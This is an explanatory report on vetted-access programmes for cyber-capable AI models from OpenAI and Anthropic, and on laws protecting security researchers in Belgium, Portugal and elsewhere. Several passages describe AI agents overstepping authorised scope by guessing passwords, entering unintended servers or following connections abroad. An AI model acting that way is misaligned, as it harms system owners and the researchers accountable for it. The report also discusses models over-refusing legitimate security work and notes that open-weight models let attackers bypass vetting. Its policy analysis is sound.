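*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 10 August 2026) explained that the company's ordinary safeguards screen requests related to hacking and also block some legitimate work. The lower tier of its Daybreak programme, Daybreak Blue, removed that screening from OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The upper tier, Daybreak Red, added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI had trained to find unknown flaws, build exploits and refuse less often.

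Anthropic has had three tiers since October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes them, and the table compares them with OpenAI's.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Finding and repairing flaws, malware analysis, responding to incidents |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organizations | Penetration testing, writing and testing exploits |
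| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Much the same as Daybreak Blue |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Much the same as Daybreak Red |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |

Individuals who want Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Organizations go through a business check by Persona, an identity-verification company, and then OpenAI decides whether they qualify. Customers must agree to work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI's terms for organizations make the customer responsible for everything that happens under its approved credentials. If a customer's agent strays into someone else's server, OpenAI can therefore argue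 that the customer should bear the cost, but the terms do not bind the server's owner.

Anthropic asks individuals for a government ID and sometimes a live selfie. An organization that wants Red Team Access must attest to a list of precautions, including background checks on staff and controls on outgoing network connections, which can also help keep an agent from straying. A penetration-testing firm needs outside evidence, such as a professional accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. It moved its existing Glasswing partners into this tier without a new review.

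Approved users still face restrictions. OpenAI's newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards for Daybreak Blue users, according to OpenAI's help page, and GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval even within Daybreak Red. Anthropic includes its Mythos models in every tier but adjusts their safeguards to the tier. An independent researcher with a passport and a paid plan can therefore apply to use a successor to Mythos 5, a model that Commerce restored first to a list of named partners in June. The successor will still refuse requests that require a higher tier than hers.

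Ordinary approval from Anthropic or OpenAI does not cover work for clients. Anthropic reviews each outside service separately. Under a managed service, the client may see finished reports but may not prompt the model. OpenAI lets partners such as IBM and CrowdStrike build its models into their security products, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

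### The 95% figure

OpenAI's announcement says that GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of advanced security requests in an internal test called the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, while the standard GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5%. Axios and *Policy Pulse* reported the same two figures in August. GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue scored 2.0%, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous specialised model, scored 57.3%.

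The word "completion" is misleading because the test measures how often a model responds to a request, not whether its answer works. OpenAI did not say how many requests it used, but they covered subjects such as getting past login checks and combining several flaws into one attack. One published example was a request for a program to get around a computer's password store and read the browser's saved cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered it, although the request did not identify the computer's owner. Preventing misuse therefore depends heavily on the checks OpenAI makes before and after it grants access.

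The models differ much less on tests of skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into working exploits and at finding serious new flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol did best on a harder exploitation test under its standard limits, and did better on a test of finding flaws and writing reports about them. The refusal rates are therefore almost no guide to how much more capable the specialised model is.

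The 2.0% also shows how little Daybreak Blue helped with offensive work in August, partly because Blue is designed for defensive tasks, which this test did not measure. But checking whether a flaw is exploitable is a normal part of research, and a researcher who needed an exploit to convince a sceptical manufacturer would have faced nearly the same refusals as an unvetted customer.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber specifically to develop exploits, so the export controls on intrusion software are more likely to cover it than a general model. Those controls apply only if OpenAI exports it.

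### The case for vetting

A penetration tester's exploit request can be identical to a thief's, so a filter that checks only the request must block both or allow both. Identity and employment checks give the provider other evidence for telling them apart. They also make customers easier to trace, and a customer's false statement that a test was authorized would help a prosecutor prove intent.

There is some evidence that defenders benefit. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, and reported them to Google, which has released a fix for one. OpenAI also says the model found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker greater control. In OpenAI's announcement, a technology chief at the security firm SpecterOps said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models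 had not resolved after weeks of occasional effort. He was an early customer whom OpenAI chose to quote, so his account is weaker evidence than the Chrome fix, which is public.

Vetting mainly lets defenders use the tools first, so they can repair some flaws before similar models are widely available. In June, Anthropic warned that cheap models with strong hacking abilities could be widely available within six to twelve months, including to criminals, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure*.

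### Who gets left out

*Policy Pulse* objects that these programmes divide researchers by institution rather than skill. This is largely right at the upper tiers. Individuals cannot apply for Daybreak Red or Anthropic's two higher tiers, however good their records, but a registered firm can offer Anthropic a recent public credit for finding a flaw as its main proof. An independent researcher might therefore improve her chances by forming a company and finding her next flaw in its name, though this would not make her more skilled or trustworthy.

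The claim that vetting favours large firms needs some qualification. Anthropic accepts universities and nonprofits as organizations and has a route for small testing firms with at least two certified testers. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services (OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). Students and independent researchers still have the least access, and according to Park and Thomas's interviews, they are also the least able to pay for a lawyer.

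Researchers abroad face other obstacles. Besides an organization's work and identity, Anthropic considers the laws of the country where the organization operates and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. Those concerns are reasonable for some governments, but a researcher can't change her country's laws, however responsibly she works. The US government's part in reviewing the top tier also gives it influence over which foreign organizations may test their own power grids with these models. In September OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government to defend civilian infrastructure, but it was under no obligation to make other countries the same offer.

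Rejected applicants have little recourse. Anthropic lets them apply again after seven days, and may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user described having Blue access for more than a month, losing it through an error that OpenAI acknowledged, and then failing the new identity check. According to the user, support staff could neither restore the old result nor change the new one. One complaint cannot show how often this happens, but Longpre and colleagues had proposed independent review for this kind of case.

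Vetted researchers also give up some confidentiality. Anthropic requires most participants to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse, and approval for Daybreak does not by itself stop OpenAI from keeping a researcher's data. This data may include details of unfixed flaws.

These checks don't apply to models with published weights. People can run a downloaded model without an account, and no company can monitor them or cut them off. Attackers can therefore avoid vetting by using an open model, though for now it may be weaker. Independent researchers can also use open models when a company has refused them, as the testers of 2024 did with Llama 2. As open models improve, vetting will do less to stop attackers, but honest customers of hosted models will still have to go through it.

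### State laws on attacks that models assist

New state laws give developers another reason to be cautious. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten bills in seven states, including four that are now law in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. They require large developers to publish safety plans, reduce the risk of catastrophes and report incidents. None creates an offence for researchers or protects those who use a model for authorized testing.

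States describe the risk differently. A Michigan bill would require developers to plan for a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", without mentioning whether the system's owner agreed to the test. California and several other states refer instead to a model that acts with no meaningful human oversight. That wording excludes testing in which a person directs each step, but it could cover an agent left running overnight on a client's network with the client's permission.

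Ordinary research does not come close to causing harm on the scale these bills address. Michigan's threshold is more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. California's is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or the same amount of damage. Disclose.io worries that developers will restrict any ability that could in theory contribute to such a disaster, because they can't tell in advance which request will. It presents this as an inference and acknowledges that companies were refusing offensive-security requests before the bills existed.

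The inference is plausible, but a developer can also reduce the risk by vetting its customers, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do. The bills may therefore push companies towards more vetting as much as more refusals. Either result is worse for an independent researcher than for an approved firm.

Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that damages data or a system. A test that the owner has approved is therefore outside the risk the developer must plan for, though the developer may still refuse to help with it.

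## Countries that protect security researchers by statute

A company's promise covers only its own systems. Belgium and Portugal have wider legal protections that can cover people who test a system without asking the owner. To be protected, researchers must keep within strict limits and report what they find to both the owner and the authorities.

Belgium's rules have applied since 15 February 2023, according to News.belgium (2024). A law of April 2024 revised them while implementing NIS2, an EU directive on the cybersecurity of essential services. Portugal also protected researchers through its NIS2 decree, which adds an exemption to the country's Cybercrime Law. Portugal published the decree on 4 December 2025, and Garrigues' *new legal framework for cybersecurity* gives 3 April 2026 as its effective date. The Cybercrime Law punishes accessing a computer without permission with up to a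 year in prison or a fine, according to the text published by the Council of Europe.

### Purpose, payment and methods

In Belgium, a researcher must act without intent to defraud or harm, according to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, the national authority that receives vulnerability reports. The Centre suggests that researchers identify themselves to the organization while testing, for example in the header of their requests. Portuguese law is stricter and requires that finding flaws and improving security be the researcher's only aim, according to Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution*. Sammy Azdoufal's early access to DJI's servers would fail that test, and it would also fail under the US charging policy.

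Neither the Belgian nor the Portuguese law protects someone who finds a flaw and then demands a fee. In Belgium, researchers may not try to earn money from a discovery unless the organization agreed beforehand to pay, for instance through a reward programme. Descriptions of the Portuguese rule vary. *A Safer Future for Security Research* (Woolslayer, 2025) refers to improper financial gain, *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* (Infosecurity Magazine) refers to any purpose of economic advantage, and Hackread refers to earnings beyond normal professional pay. A salaried tester is probably safe under all three descriptions, but a freelancer who hopes for a reward can't be sure.

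Both countries require proportionate methods. Under the Belgian guidance, a researcher who can demonstrate a flaw on a small scale must stop there and may not use it to find out how far into the system it leads. The researcher therefore gives up useful evidence, because manufacturers often judge a flaw by how far it leads.

Portugal bans researchers from overloading a service, deceiving staff, phishing, stealing passwords and installing malware. The Belgian authority gives much the same methods, along with spam and automated password guessing, as examples of what may be disproportionate "depending on the context". It also accepts that unauthorized access, copying data and building hacking tools may be proportionate. The protection does not cover breaking into a building to reach a computer, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers.

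### Reports, data and publication

A Belgian researcher who discovers a potential flaw must send a short notice to both the organization and the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium within 24 hours. Within 72 hours of the discovery, she must send them a full report with steps to reproduce the flaw. Both periods start when she should reasonably have known of the flaw, after a reasonable time for checking. If she misses either deadline, she loses the protection.

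Portugal requires researchers to report their findings immediately to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre. Accounts differ on a third recipient. Hackread and Infosecurity Magazine name the data-protection regulator, while Woolslayer names the "data holder". If that term means the people the data describes, a researcher who opened a customer database might have to contact every customer in it.

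Portugal requires a researcher to delete any data within 10 days of the flaw being fixed, and Belgium requires it within a reasonable time after she reports the flaw. The Belgian authority also treats her as a data controller under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, so she must process as little personal data as possible, store it securely, and report within 72 hours any loss that puts people at risk.

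Belgium's most demanding condition for an academic is that she needs consent from the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium to publish details that would identify the flaw, the organization or the method. According to the Centre's *FAQ on the legal vulnerability reporting procedure*, she may treat 90 days without a refusal as consent. The camera researcher would not need the statutory protection for work on her own device if she committed no offence, so she could avoid this condition. To publish such details about a flaw in the maker's server, she would have to wait for consent or for the 90 days to pass.

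For researchers who meet its conditions, the Belgian law excuses specific offences of hacking, interception and breach of professional secrecy, and it protects them from civil as well as criminal liability. It does not cover copyright, so the EU's Software Directive still governs any decompiling. The Centre gives a view on whether a researcher met the conditions, but only the judicial authorities can decide. Researchers therefore find out whether they are protected only after they have acted, but the Belgian law binds the judge, unlike the US charging policy.

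Belgium makes exceptions for police, intelligence services, nuclear sites, courts and a few other bodies. A researcher needs a written agreement with them before she starts.

### How much researchers use the protection

There is little public evidence of how the law works in practice. The Centre honours its best reporters on a "Wall of Fame", but its guidance doesn't include the number of reports or any case in which a defendant relied on the law. It also ran Hack The Government 2024, an event in which selected researchers tested federal systems at the government's invitation. The event therefore provides little evidence of how the law treats people who test without an invitation.

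Portugal's exemption had been in force for only eight months by December 2026. While the government was still preparing it, a lawyer quoted in VdA's *Cybersecurity law* (2025) warned that courts and officials should interpret the exemption cautiously so that it would not undermine the aim of making organizations more secure.

Even good statistics would not capture the full effect of these statutes, because when a researcher reports a flaw and never hears from the police, there is no record of whether the law or the owner's good sense protected her.

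### An AI agent under the Belgian and Portuguese conditions

Suppose the camera researcher lives in Belgium, the maker's server is there too, and the maker has no programme for outside testers. She uses an AI agent on the server and then lets it look for the same flaw elsewhere.

An agent can check thousands of systems overnight. The small-scale rule counts heavily against entering them all, since entering one or two would prove that the flaw exists. Azdoufal's vacuum scanner would have failed this test even if his intentions were good. A researcher could reply that proof of a flaw at one organization does not show that another is exposed. The Belgian procedure covers flaws that affect several organizations, and researchers should send each one a separate report. A scan can probably be proportionate if it only reads what each server shows every visitor, such as a version number, and puts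 little load on the servers, but entering thousands of systems to confirm the result would be very hard to defend.

The deadlines also limit how many systems a researcher can have an agent test. If the agent found the flaw at 300 organizations, she would have 24 hours to notify each of them and the Centre, and 72 hours to send full reports. The agent could draft these, but sending 300 of them unchecked would be irresponsible. Leaving the findings unread would not give her more time, because the deadlines run from when she should have known about the flaw. A sensible researcher would give the agent no more systems than she can report on in a day.

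The agent's choice of method is riskier still. An agent that fails to get in one way may start guessing passwords, or may find a working password and use it. Under the CFAA, an intrusion that the researcher had forbidden would probably not be intentional. But a researcher who relies on the Belgian law has already deliberately entered the server without the owner's permission. If the agent then breaks one of the law's conditions, she may lose her excuse for the access she did intend. The Centre's guidance leaves some doubt about whether she would be liable for all of the access or only for the part that broke the conditions. She should therefore block the prohibited methods in the software that runs the agent, since instructing the agent not to use them may not be enough.

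Whether a researcher can vouch for the data depends on her records. Under the GDPR, consulting personal data counts as processing it, so opening customer files is processing even if the agent opens them and she never sees them. The Centre recommends keeping a log of her actions, which would show what the agent opened. But a log that reproduces the files is itself a copy that she must protect and delete. It would be better for the agent to record the kinds of data a file contains, for example names and addresses, without copying the data itself.

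A Portuguese researcher who uses a model on a provider's computers can delete her own copies of the data but not the provider's. If the provider keeps her data, as Anthropic does with most vetted users, she could not promise that all of it would be gone within 10 days of the fix, unless she had kept it from reaching the model.

The same upload may also count as disclosure. In Belgium she may not share identifying details of a flaw with "third parties not involved in the research" unless the Centre agrees. She could argue, as with decompiled code, that the provider only rents her a tool. The GDPR supports this somewhat by analogy, because it does not treat a company that processes data only on someone's instructions as a third party. The argument is weaker if the provider trains models on her conversations or its staff read them to look for misuse, because the provider is then using her findings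 for its own purposes. The Belgian guidance does not mention AI tools. The Portuguese duty of confidentiality, as Infosecurity Magazine describes it, has no exception for people involved in the research, so using a hosted model is riskier there. Running a model on her own computer avoids both problems, though that model may be less capable.

### When the system is in another country

The Belgian protection depends on where the tested system is, not where its owner is based. If a researcher in Ghent tests a Belgian shop's website that runs on a server in Virginia, Belgian law protects her only in Belgium. Prosecutors in the United States could treat the server as a protected computer under the CFAA, and its owner could sue her there. The Centre warns that the same applies if only part of a system is abroad, which is common with cloud hosting and hard to see from outside. Using an agent makes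 mistakes more likely because it can follow a connection from a Belgian server to a foreign one before she notices. She can reduce the risk by checking where the server is and restricting the agent to that address.

### Manufacturers' reports under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital components. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of these products have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours, and a final report on a 14-day deadline. The duty also covers severe security incidents (Nauwelaerts, 2025, in *Cybersecurity 2025*). The first two deadlines match Belgium's deadlines for researchers, but they run from the moment the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation or incident.

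The reports go to public authorities, which share them across the EU. An EU act published by the Council of the EU lets the national team that first receives a report delay passing it on, for example if another team can't keep it confidential.

None of this gives a researcher immunity. It may help her indirectly, because a manufacturer that learns of an ongoing attack from her must now tell the authorities. If she is the only person who has used the flaw, the manufacturer probably has nothing to report under this duty, and it can still threaten her.

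### Reform in Britain, Germany and Latvia

Belgium's law was unusually broad when it took effect. A legal officer at the Centre told The Daily Swig (*New legal protections for security researchers could be the strongest*) that the Netherlands relied on a promise from prosecutors, Lithuania protected only research on critical infrastructure, and France and Slovakia fell short of full protection. He was comparing his own country's law with other countries' laws, but his claims are specific enough to check.

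In Britain, Security Minister Dan Jarvis announced on 3 December 2025 that the government wanted to add a defence to the Computer Misuse Act that would protect researchers "as long as they meet certain safeguards". According to Woolslayer, a researcher could raise the defence even if she had committed every element of the offence. She might still face arrest and a trial before a court accepted it. In July 2026 Pisaniello and colleagues still described the Act's definition of computer crime as overbroad. The government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October, but Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes measures on AI incidents and information sharing, not a researcher defence.

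Germany's justice ministry published a draft in November 2024 to protect people who report flaws to manufacturers in good faith, but the governing coalition collapsed that month. An interior ministry draft of July 2026 could make researchers less willing to report. According to *Policy Pulse*, it would require the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which receives reports to get flaws fixed, to pass them to the foreign intelligence service. This would include reports of flaws unknown to the manufacturer, which an intelligence service may prefer to keep open. The 2026 draft would matter less if reporting to the BSI were voluntary, but a protection modelled on Belgium's would force researchers to choose between legal safety and control over who learns of the flaw.

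From 29 July to 28 August 2026, Latvia's defence ministry consulted on letting researchers test the systems of essential services and critical infrastructure operators. The draft would let researchers access data only as far as needed to find a flaw. They could not place a disproportionate burden on the system or endanger its security, data or operation. Organizations that receive a report would have to fix the flaw and tell the national authority. According to the explanatory note, they could not use their own programme rules to narrow researchers' rights under the draft.

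*Policy Pulse* objects that the draft never mentions the researcher's intent, so someone who tests carefully could lose protection because a fragile server crashed. The note makes this harsher by resolving doubts in the organization's favour and forbidding researchers to use a flaw to check its impact. Belgium handles the same risk better by treating damage as disproportionate when it was reasonably foreseeable. The difference is large with an AI agent, because a Latvian researcher would be responsible for even its unpredictable mistakes, while a Belgian one could argue that she took every reasonable precaution. *Policy Pulse* proposes adding an intent requirement and letting a researcher rebut the presumption that a bad outcome ends her protection.

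The draft also leaves Latvia's Criminal Law unchanged. According to the note, permitted testing would not be a crime under that law, but the note does not bind prosecutors or courts. Researchers have recent reason to worry because on 29 June, a month before the consultation opened, police began criminal proceedings against Elvis Strazdiņš, a security expert who had publicly analysed a breach at Latvijas Valsts meži, the state forestry company.
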